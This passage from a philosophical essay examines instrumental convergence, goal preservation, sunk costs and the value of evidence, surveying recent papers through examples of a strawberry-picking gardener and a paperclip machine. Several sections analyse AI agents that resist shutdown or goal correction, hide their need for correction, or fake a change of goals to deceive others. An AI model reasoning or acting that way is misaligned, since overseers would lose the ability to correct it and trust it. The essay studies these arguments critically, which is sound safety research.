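The bias towards later choices works much like the junction, because Sia is comparing one option with the best of several others. Gallow points out that the bias doesn't always favour staying alive. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, a Sia with random desires will probably play, because only playing can lead to further choices. Here keeping options open conflicts with self-preservation, though both are supposed to be convergent goals.

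A commenter on the draft thought Gallow had proved too little to reject the rest of Bostrom's list. One of Gallow's propositions is that, for any two acts or complete plans, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. The commenter replied that nearly all the best plans might still begin with the same step, such as improving her technology. That seems right, and the junction example shows that the two claims are compatible. A beats B in half of all draws and beats C in half, yet setting off towards the junction is the better first step in two thirds of draws. Gallow had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that technology might also make her future less predictable, which counts against improving it, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

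### Promoting a goal, compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, which these arguments tend to take for granted. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more probable, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and the baseline can't be doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job only if he does nothing, because any follow-up would disqualify him. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does.

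Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, is that an action promotes a goal only in contrast to some other action. On this view, acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none plausibly promotes almost any goal, but that is worrying only if an agent has to choose between those two. It would be more dangerous if extreme amounts promoted almost any goal better than moderate amounts do, but for many goals they don't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

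The same question is useful for flawed plans, although Sharadin doesn't apply it to them. Take the gardener that wants edible strawberries, and suppose again that the flamethrower has one chance in a hundred of leaving any. Using the flamethrower promotes the gardener's goal compared with standing still, but not compared with picking by hand. Someone who says that a single-minded agent has a reason to carry on because its plan might work is comparing the plan with standing still, perhaps without noticing.

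### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to two other claims, Goal Realization (certain things would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue those things). Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

One reason the first claim doesn't lead to the second is that an agent can have competing values, as in Thorstad's example of the bank robbery. Another is that the pursuit takes time and other resources. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. The third claim is also much stronger than the second. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few commit serious crimes for it, and very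 few try to take over the world.

Thorstad thinks the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't close these gaps. He says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more dangerous. An agent acts on the values it has, so a count of rearrangements is evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged sets of values.

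He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. You could reply that a clever agent would realise that these states are much the same and value them accordingly. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and this problem affects the original argument about shutdown as well.

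How damaging this is depends on what we know about the agent. If careful training has given it roughly the intended values, counting rearrangements isn't informative. If training often goes wrong in unpredictable ways, treating the agent's goal as random is more reasonable, though still crude. Thorstad argues that language models are much less prone to simple mistakes about what people want. For example, he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is fairly weak evidence of what a system would do, and later sections cover stronger evidence.

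### Goals that can absorb any amount of resources

Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that these examples concern modest goals. Buying a stick of gum doesn't take a million dollars, but an agent calculating the decimals of pi could always use another computer. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about one small region of space could use the resources of the rest of the universe to plan for that region and defend it. He expects acquiring resources to become much easier. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it needs only one successful launch for the copies to continue the expansion, so even resources of little use to the agent would be worth acquiring.

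Tarsney adds that his ranking problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of his agents would find this tempting unless their prospects were already excellent or pursuing it had severe drawbacks. He remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

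Sharadin has two answers to the argument from open-ended goals. The first is that Bostrom hasn't shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended. The second is that having vast resources is different from trying to get them. Trying is difficult and could fail disastrously, so a moderate attempt might serve even an open-ended goal better than an all-out one. Bostrom's example of spacecraft that take few resources to build is a good reply to the second answer, but only for an agent that has the technology and no serious rivals. Bostrom himself says that other agents may often find expansion not worthwhile.

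He could also reply to the first answer with his agent that makes 32 paperclips, which keeps finding uses for resources because it is never completely certain it has succeeded. But this reply works only if the agent cares about nothing else. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent's remaining doubt is one in a million. Another round of tests can then gain it at most a millionth, so even a very slight preference for leaving other people's iron ore alone would make it stop.

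The defenders therefore have a strong argument about a particular kind of agent, one with an open-ended goal, no competing values and an easy route to power, but they have to assume the first two features. Every agent in these theorems has a single aim only in the weak sense that it maximises its expected utility. Its utility function can give weight to strawberries, the kitchen staff, promises and a tidy garden all at once. It can also level off, so that a second basket of strawberries adds almost nothing.

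Instrumental convergence explains why an agent that makes paperclips and an agent that calculates pi might both try to get hold of the same computers. It doesn't explain why either agent cares about only one thing, or why no amount of it is enough. The explanation for that depends on how people built the agent, what they rewarded during training and what it learned.

### Why convergence favours changing a bad plan

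Some convergent goals, such as gathering information, work against stubbornness. Tarsney points out that an agent loses nothing by gathering free information, since it can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Checking a doubtful plan is therefore useful for almost any goal when the information is free.

Open options are another, and they are valuable only to an agent willing to use them. In the junction example, suppose the agent would continue to B however much it preferred C. The junction is then worth no more to it than B alone, and beats A in half of draws instead of two thirds. Similarly, an agent that would follow its original plan whatever it discovered would gain nothing from keeping alternatives available.

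Gallow's results allow for an agent that chooses a contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, even if sticking to it later stops maximising expected utility. The plan covers each situation the agent might find itself in, so it can include turning back if the road is blocked. Committing to such a plan therefore doesn't require deciding in advance to ignore bad news.

For a failing plan, then, convergence mostly gives the agent reasons to find the fault and try something else. If the goal is misstated, as when the gardener wants only "strawberries picked", the agent has much the same reasons to gather information and improve its methods, but doing so would make the gardener more efficient at filling the kitchen with charcoal. It would also have a reason to resist if the cook tried to switch it off, because it can't pick strawberries while it is off. To the cook, the gardener would seem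 to be persisting in a plan after learning that the plan was a mistake, and convergence would partly explain its behavior. But the gardener would give up the flamethrower at once for anything that picked strawberries faster.

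## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

Suppose the cook stops arguing with the gardener that wants only "strawberries picked" and offers to correct its goal, so that from tomorrow it would want edible strawberries. Most people who write about instrumental convergence would expect the gardener to refuse, because they count goal preservation among the convergent instrumental goals. Some philosophers have recently argued that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goal.

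### The case for keeping a goal

In the standard argument for keeping a goal, which Häggström used against Müller and Cannon, a machine that values only paperclips can either keep that goal or let its engineers replace it with making thumbtacks. The machine expects to produce 100 paperclips if it keeps the goal and 5 if it doesn't, since it would finish the current batch before turning to thumbtacks. Because it still values only paperclips when it compares these outcomes, it prefers to keep the goal.

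The machine would resist the engineers even at poor odds. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails, they scrap it and it makes no paperclips. Resisting then has an expected utility of 100p, which is better than giving in whenever p is above 1/20.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes two conditions of this argument explicit. The agent must care purely about maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. (The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow found in his randomly chosen agent is a weaker result, because it only makes preservation more likely.)

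For software, Bostrom considers goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies may not need any particular body, provided that something with its goals carries on. But he also describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it has different ones. It might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that they'll make deals with it.
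- Others have preferences about its goals, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter, so it deletes that part.

In all of these cases the agent's present goals favour the change, so the same comparison that usually leads an agent to keep its goal leads it to change. For example, if the paperclip machine also valued doing what its engineers want, with a weight of 150, it would expect 155 from accepting the thumbtack goal and 100 from refusing.

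In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies his earlier point about competing values to self-preservation, which may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. The same is true of goal preservation.

### The timing problem

The objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) would apply even to an agent with only one goal. It depends on a distinction between means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) and ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). For example, Marian has a problem with means if she wants to paint a wall blue but never buys any paint, and she may have a problem with ends if there is no good reason to want a blue wall.

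Southan and colleagues argue that defenders of instrumental convergence can appeal only to means-rationality. The convergence thesis covers agents with almost any final goal, including ones that nobody would adopt for good reasons, such as counting grains of sand. Its defenders usually also hold the orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a superintelligence chooses its ends well. Ends-rationality wouldn't help them much anyway, because an agent that examines its ends might find a reason to give them up.

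So the defenders have to show that an agent that drops its goal fails to take the means to some goal it has. Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and her wish for a blue wall will disappear overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she wants a blue wall and paints. On the second day she no longer wants one and stops painting. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never means-irrational.

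Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so is usually rational. They deny only that abandoning the goal is irrational, and they don't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. On their view, the paperclip machine may keep its goal because 100 is more than 5, but abandoning it would not be a mistake.

One theory of instrumental reason fits this claim fairly well. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way defends the view that rationality requires us either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Marian can meet this requirement by painting the wall or by giving up on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this view treats every way of complying as equally good. Marian could also comply by ceasing to believe that she needs paint, which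 seems less rational. But this objection counts more against wishful thinking than against dropping an end.

### Deciding while the goal is still there

The obvious reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian still wants a blue wall on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She knows that the wall won't turn blue unless she keeps wanting it to, so by not pressing the button she fails to take a necessary means to her goal.

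They answer that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you'll need to achieve your goal later, but that the goal itself is a special kind of means. If Marian throws away her brushes, then tomorrow she'll want a blue wall and be unable to paint one. If she gives up the goal instead, the wall still won't be blue, but she'll no longer want it to be.

One critic replied that this puts the irrationality in the wrong place. Someone is means-irrational because she fails to take the means, whether or not she later reaches the goal, so Marian's mistake happens when she decides about the button.

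The critic seems right, because the answer from Southan and colleagues would excuse too much. Suppose a woman who knows she'll die tonight wants her children to inherit her house, but tears up her will. She'll have no goals by the time the house goes to somebody else, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has. Tearing up the will is still an obviously bad way to leave the house to her children. If losing the goal itself is special, it must be for some reason beyond the fact that nobody who wanted the result is left to be disappointed.

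More general work on instrumental rationality gives the critic some further support. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero argues that people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend even before they start doing it. If so, Marian can be irrational before the second day.

It may not matter whether we can find the moment of Marian's mistake. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a would-be novelist might take every day off, although no single day off would ruin the book. Southan and colleagues could fairly answer that the novelist wants to write the book the whole time, whereas Marian loses her goal halfway through.

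Their argument works better when there is no gap between the decision and the change. If Marian simply loses interest in the wall, she never has the goal while rejecting a means to it, so she doesn't violate the wide-scope requirement. But an AI that foresees a modification to its goal and chooses whether to allow it is much more like Marian with the button.

### Goals about the whole future

Other critics objected that Southan and colleagues must have a strange agent in mind. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions that each produce 10 paperclips today, but one of them also changes its goal to baking cakes. An agent that considers only today's paperclips will be indifferent between the actions, while one that also considers tomorrow's will see that it would lose them by changing its goal.

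Looking ahead isn't quite enough, though, because it also matters which values the agent uses to judge what it sees. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the state of the world on each future day, V₀ for the agent's present way of valuing states, and V₁, V₂ and so on for the ways it will value them on those days. It could try to maximise the expected value of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

or of

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

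The first agent judges every day by the values it has now, so it treats a lack of paperclips next year as a reason not to change its goal. The second judges each day by whatever it will value on that day, so if it can, it will immediately give itself a very easy goal, such as wanting two and two to make four. An agent with the first formula will usually protect its goal, even though neither formula refers to goal preservation.

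Defenders of the timing problem reply that it assumes neither short-sightedness nor the second formula. They say an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still take into account that it will have a different goal later, by which the missing paperclips won't be a failure. This is hard to reconcile with the first formula, in which the missing paperclips lower the total no matter who wants them. It makes more sense if having a goal means only intending to bring something about, with no view on what should happen once the intention is gone. Southan and colleagues use a broad notion of a goal, and some of their critics think that anything so easy to give up isn't a goal.

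Southan has described the paper's target as narrow and finds it plausible that AIs will have preferences like those in the first formula. Such AIs would protect their goals because of those preferences, not because instrumental rationality alone requires it. Southan adds that anyone who argues this way is assuming more than Omohundro and Bostrom would like, since the two wanted their thesis to cover minds radically different from any we know.

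The critics have mostly made these objections in online discussions. In the 2026 paper on shutdown, Thorstad cites Southan and colleagues in a footnote as pushback against the convergence argument, along with Gallow and Sharadin, but he doesn't discuss the timing problem or rely on it. The timing problem may be most useful for showing which assumption leads to the standard argument's conclusion. Most of the literature on convergence assumes something like "maximise this fixed function over the whole future", which is usually enough to rule out a change of ends, whereas it isn't obvious that "take the means to your ends" is enough.

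### Goals too complicated to write down

The standard argument also assumes that the agent already has a definite goal to protect. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a superintelligence would start with one. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap when used. If an object counts only when it has a reasonable chance of clipping paper, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips would defeat its own purpose.

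Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, and Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence would have to learn any complex goal. But it is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. It would need a standard by which its present goal falls short, and that standard then seems to be its real final goal. Without a standard, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

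Petersen looks for a solution in specificationism, the view that part of practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more precise. The standard for doing this is overall coherence among the agent's beliefs and desires, which is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a goal can't coherently both require and forbid clips under 20 nanometres, so the agent has to resolve the conflict. Petersen concludes that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that this leaves room for ethics to influence the goal.

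Petersen also tries to use goal preservation against Bostrom. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined Hortense, who is indifferent to future Tuesdays in the way Parfit described. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, although she knows that when Tuesday comes she'll be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Bostrom says that someone like this could be perfectly good at instrumental reasoning. Petersen replies that Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, which makes her instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own account of goal preservation.

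If Southan and colleagues are right that merely changing goals isn't irrational, this reply fails, but Petersen's argument about vague goals doesn't depend on it. Becoming coherent may not give an agent good goals, though. Petersen acknowledges that a coherent Caligula, who wants to maximise suffering, seems possible, and he sets aside simple goals as a separate problem. A gardener that hasn't settled whether charcoal counts as a strawberry could take the cook's protests into account when it decides, but it would be just as coherent if it counted whatever arrives in the kitchen as a strawberry.

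### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Bostrom's first exception, changing goals to make a better impression, is the subject of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). The paper's main example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that promises to reward a woman named Alice if she is nice to it.

Suppose, using numbers that aren't in the paper, that the AGI gains 10 paperclips if Alice is nice and uses up 3 if it rewards her as promised. Once she has been nice, it gets 10 by breaking its promise and only 7 by keeping it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AGI gets nothing. Now suppose the AGI visibly changes its utility function to subtract 5 whenever it breaks a promise. Breaking its promise to Alice would then give it a utility of 5, while keeping it would give 7, so she can trust it. She is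 nice, and the AGI ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that likely cover most cases in which an AGI would have reason to change its utility function: it expects the change to lead to better results by the standard of its old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI much more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. An AGI with a few strong rivals would probably make some modifications, and one competing to survive among thousands of equals might give up nearly all of its original goal.

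In one story, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will turn it off. It gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later extends its concern to humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. The reasoning for preserving a goal now applies to its new goal, so it even searches its own code in case its past self planted something that would switch the old one back on.

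Miller and colleagues think that an AGI's goals would depend partly on its intelligence, because a more intelligent AGI would be better at seeing these advantages. They present this as a counterexample to a strong orthogonality thesis, which is supposed to hold in every environment. It does not refute a weaker version, which requires only that some suitable environment exists for each combination of goal and intelligence. The result depends heavily on the other agents being able to tell a real change of goal from a fake one, since the AGI's first choice in the story would have been to keep its goal and fool everyone.

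### Correcting a plan and correcting a goal

Keeping a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to continue with a failing plan. Suppose the paperclip machine's production line has a fault, and the machine will make 5 paperclips if it carries on and 80 if it stops for repairs. The longer it expects to go on valuing paperclips, the more it has to gain from stopping. Bostrom's argument for preservation applies only to final goals, and the production line is a means to one. There may be other reasons to stick to a plan, such as those in the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intentions.

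Goal preservation matters much more when the goal is misstated. The gardener that wants "strawberries picked" expects to get less of what it wants if it lets the cook correct it. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, it has a reason to refuse, and perhaps to hide that it needs correcting. If Southan and colleagues are right, it could accept the correction without being irrational. But that wouldn't reassure the cook much, because the gardener could still refuse.

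The cook might do better with a gardener whose goal already allows for the possibility that it misunderstood her. Miller and colleagues note that an AGI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false doesn't have to change its utility function when it finds the proof. Similarly, a gardener that wanted to bring the cook whatever she had in mind could learn from her protests and put down the flamethrower without changing its goal.

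## When continuing with a probably mistaken plan has the higher expected value

The gardener might conclude from the cook's protests that its plan is probably wrong and still have no reason to stop. Whether it should stop also depends on its alternatives and on what happens if the plan fails.

Suppose a gardener that wants edible strawberries is digging a channel to bring water from a stream to a dry strawberry bed. With a few metres left to dig, it learns that it may have misjudged the slope, and it now puts the probability that the channel is flawed at 0.7. Finishing the channel costs 10, in whatever units the gardener uses to compare outcomes. A working channel is worth 100 and a flawed one, which would stay dry, is worth nothing. The expected utility of finishing is

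0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

If the only alternative is to carry water in buckets, which would certainly save strawberries worth 15, the gardener should finish the channel even though it expects the channel to fail. If it could instead borrow a water tank and save strawberries worth 25, it should stop digging, even though it considers the channel no more likely to fail. Finishing is the better choice if the probability of a flaw is below 0.75 when the alternative is buckets, or below 0.65 when it is the tank.

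An agent can accept that its plan is probably wrong and still reasonably continue, because whether it should stop also depends on the alternatives.

The balance changes if a flawed channel would do harm. Say that water running the wrong way would flood the greenhouse and do a further 50 of damage. Finishing is then worth

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 − 10 = −15,

and the gardener should stop even if the alternative is to do nothing. Loosemore's nanny seems so obviously irrational partly because a mistake about the dopamine drip would be a disaster, so she would need to be nearly certain before going ahead. But the 50 enters the calculation only if the gardener cares about the greenhouse. If its goal covers strawberries and nothing else, finishing is still worth 20 to it, however upset the cook is. (An agent can also be uncertain about what it ought to count as damage, which the next section discusses.)

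### What a check is worth

So far the gardener has chosen between finishing and stopping, but it could also survey the slope first. Suppose the survey always reveals whether the channel is flawed, and the alternative is the buckets. With probability 0.3 the gardener learns that the channel is sound, finishes it and gets 100 − 10 = 90. With probability 0.7 it finds the flaw and fetches the buckets. Before subtracting the cost of the survey, this is worth

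0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 15 = 37.5.

The best the gardener can do without the survey is 20, so it should survey first if the survey costs less than 17.5. A gardener that keeps digging because 20 is more than 15 has overlooked its best option.

If a flawed channel would flood the greenhouse, surveying first still has an expected value of 37.5, because the gardener would never finish a channel it knew was flawed. Without the survey, the gardener would now choose the buckets, so the survey raises the expected value by 22.5.

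Less accurate checks can be useful too. Suppose that of ten channels that look like this one, three are sound and seven are flawed, and that a quick test clears all three sound channels and two of the flawed ones. If the test clears the gardener's channel, the probability that it is sound rises to 3/5, and finishing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 (again leaving out the greenhouse). The test clears half of such channels, so testing first is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 15 = 32.5, which is 12.5 more than finishing without testing. The test adds value only because its result can change what the gardener does.

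The general result behind these numbers is that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and raises it if the evidence might change its choice. Philosophers usually credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967. Frank Ramsey had already reached it in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931, as Torsell points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

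The proof is short. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results of looking, and let a* be the act the agent would choose without looking. The expected utility of a* is the average of what a* is worth after each result, weighted by the probability of that result:

EU(a*) = P(e₁) × EU(a* given e₁) + P(e₂) × EU(a* given e₂) + …

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result instead:

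P(e₁) × (best EU given e₁) + P(e₂) × (best EU given e₂) + …

The agent can still choose a* after any result, so no term in the second sum is smaller than the matching term in the first. If some result with positive probability would make another act better than a*, the second sum is larger.

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out what the theorem assumes:

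- The agent maximises expected utility, and will still do so after it looks.
- It updates by conditionalising, which means that its new probability for anything is its old probability for that thing given what it has learned.
- What it learns is true, and is always exactly one of a fixed set of possible answers.
- Looking is free. It also leaves the agent with the same options and doesn't affect how they would turn out.

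The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will end up better off, because true evidence can mislead. In an example from Pettigrew, someone thinks that sunshine, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so they would stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. This raises the expected utility of going out to 10, so they go out, but it's windy and they get 6 instead of 8. Still, before they learn whether it's raining, the expected utility of finding out first is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3, which is more than the 8 they would get by staying in without checking.

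Gathering evidence usually takes time or other resources. The agent can subtract the value of what it uses from the benefit of the evidence, and Pettigrew adds that it should also consider what else it could have done with the time. A slow check might ruin a plan that would have worked. If the strawberries wither during the survey, so that a working channel is worth only 40 by the end, checking first is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 15 = 19.5. The gardener should then keep digging without surveying. Working out whether to check also takes time, which is a problem for the simulated agents in a later section.

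### Agents that would rather not look

Some philosophers think a rational agent can refuse even free evidence. They often begin with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would choose £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also choose a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility, yet the choices don't seem foolish.

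The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice that allows for risk aversion. An agent starts from the worst outcome an option could have and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argued that looking for more evidence before deciding is sometimes irrational, because the possible gains don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

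We can see how this happens by giving the gardener the quick test again, free of charge, and having it square its probabilities. The worst outcome of finishing is −10, so finishing without a test is worth −10 + 0.3² × 100 = −1. The gardener would rather use the buckets, which are worth 15. If the test clears the channel, finishing is worth −10 + 0.6² × 100 = 26, and the gardener will dig. Before the test, however, it faces a probability of 0.8 of getting at least 15 and of 0.3 of getting 90. It values testing first at

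−10 + 0.8² × 25 + 0.3² × 75 = 12.75,

which is less than 15. The gardener prefers not to run the test because it might clear a flawed channel and tempt the gardener into finishing it.

This gardener avoids evidence, but it abandons the channel and uses the buckets instead. A cautious agent could have a reason to avoid evidence and carry on if its current plan were the safe option, but a plan the agent thinks is probably mistaken is not usually safe. The gardener would still welcome a perfect survey, which could only improve on the buckets.

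Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, then avoiding evidence can even be a commendable way to form accurate beliefs. Anyone who finds this hard to accept could treat it as an objection to Buchak's theory. Agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities are a similar exception. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to them under the plausible decision theories now available. The gardener might well be such an agent, since people would rarely know that the probability of a flaw was 0.7 rather than somewhere between a half and nine tenths.

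### What the agent has already spent

The digging so far might have cost the gardener 60, which it can't get back. Counting this sunk cost, its expected total is −40 if it finishes the channel, −45 if it uses the buckets and −35 if it borrows the tank. Subtracting 60 from every option doesn't change their order, so the sunk cost gives the gardener no reason to prefer any of them.

Past spending can still matter because it reduces the work that remains. At the start, the gardener needed to spend 70 to build the whole channel. If it had known then that the probability of a flaw was 0.7, the channel's expected value would have been 0.3 × 100 − 70 = −40, and the gardener should not have started. Now that it needs to spend only 10 more, finishing has an expected value of 20. It can therefore be rational to finish a plan that would have been irrational to start. The gardener's reason to finish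 is that most of the channel already exists, and it would have the same reason if it had found the ditch by accident.

Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* uses this kind of comparison to define honouring sunk costs. Suppose you have paid $100 for an opera ticket and no longer feel like going. You are honouring a sunk cost if you go anyway but would have stayed at home had you found the ticket in the street.

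Past spending may also be evidence of a project's value. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, describe an investor who estimates a project's value, pays to begin it, and later learns what it will cost to complete. An investor who remembers the estimate can ignore the initial payment and should complete the project whenever it is worth more than the remaining cost. But if the investor has forgotten the estimate, a large initial payment suggests that the project once looked very promising. The same can happen in an organisation when a new executive inherits a plan without the reasons for it.

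The same information can also count against continuing. If high early costs tend to go with high later ones, as when the first few metres of a channel turn out to be solid rock, having spent a lot is a reason to expect higher costs ahead. Signs of past optimism also provide little evidence to an agent that has learned why it was optimistic. If the gardener dug 60 units' worth of ditch because it trusted its estimate of the slope, the length of the ditch is no evidence that the estimate was right.

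*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) adds reputation and limits on time and money to the reasons for taking past spending into account. An agent that has used up most of its budget may be unable to afford a better plan, and one that often abandons projects may struggle to recruit partners. In these cases too, the agent is considering future consequences.

Some philosophers, including Thomas Kelly in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), go further and defend giving weight to the past for its own sake. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes, Kelly considers people who sacrificed for a valuable project but can't complete it themselves. Someone else can finish it so that their efforts weren't in vain, which Kelly calls redeeming those efforts. It seems reasonable to want this, so past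 sacrifices can give a person a reason to continue.

Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, thinks the idea is interesting but needs an account of which past actions deserve redemption. The Boston Red Sox kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Playing him every day could hardly redeem the decision to sign him, because he was so unlikely to hit well.

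The same problem limits how far Kelly's argument can justify continuing with a plan that is probably flawed. Suppose the gardener places an extra value v on redeeming its digging, which it can do only if the channel works. It then has to discount v by the chance of failure, just as it discounts the rest of the channel's value. Finishing is worth 0.3 × (100 + v) − 10, which beats the water tank only if v is greater than about 17.

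Doody's defence of honouring sunk costs doesn't require the project to succeed. He argues that people honour sunk costs to hide what he calls diachronic misfortune, which means ending up worse off than if they had chosen differently earlier. If you go to the opera, you can tell yourself and others that you wanted to go all along. Nobody feels the same pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day, because wearing it wouldn't hide that the rental was a waste. Doody thinks people depend on looking like competent and predictable teammates, and have come to care about flattering stories for their own sake. If they do care about such stories, it isn't irrational to let that influence their choices.

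One objection is that this isn't honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, everyone who had bought one would have an excellent reason to attend, but the reason would be the explosion and not the $100 they had paid. Doody answers that in his account the spending is much more closely connected to the reason to attend, because the spending itself makes staying at home look like a failure. If critics insist on a narrower definition, he says, hardly anyone honours sunk costs, and there is no common fallacy to warn people about.

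In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen takes a position between Doody and the textbooks. Kauppinen argues that going to a worse concert because you paid for the ticket is irrational, even if you have a coherent preference for using what you've paid for, because using the ticket doesn't make buying it a better investment. But suppose Jerry, a lawyer who once struggled with addiction, can choose between two equally good jobs, one of which involves helping young people with similar problems. Taking that job could make his bad years count for something. Kauppinen concludes that past costs like these are not completely sunk, because what Jerry does now can still change their value for him.

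These defences assume that the agent also cares about something else, such as other people's sacrifices, its reputation or the shape of its life. Doody accepts that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose primary desire is to make as much money as possible. The same should hold for an agent that wants only paperclips or only strawberries, so an extremely single-minded agent has less excuse than we do for sticking with a plan because of what it has already spent. It might still protect its reputation so that others will help it later. Weatherson is less impressed by such strategic reasons. He compares them to throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which can be clever but becomes a terrible strategy if circumstances change even slightly.

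Another defence of persistence applies to agents that can't rank their options. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes sticking with a past decision as a way to create stability. This wouldn't help a gardener that knows the tank is worth 25 and the channel 20, but the next sections return to the value of stability.

### Doubting the reasoning without finding the error

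The gardener could locate a possible fault in its plan because it knew the slope was in doubt, but an agent with unreliable reasoning can't do this. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about one's own reliability.

In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), the philosopher David Christensen imagines a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes drugs. A nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. A well-rested colleague with the same test results could ignore this, because it isn't evidence about the patient's disease. Christensen argues that the resident should still become less confident and recheck the diagnosis. He accepts that if the resident's reasoning was perfect, the symptoms still support the diagnosis, and the resident has to set aside good reasons because of a misleading warning.

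Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that such warnings undermine good reasoning in this way. In *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010), she argues that someone who has reasoned well and ignores a misleading warning can still know the conclusion. She considers the person unreasonable because they follow a bad policy, one that would also lead them to keep their beliefs when the warning was correct.

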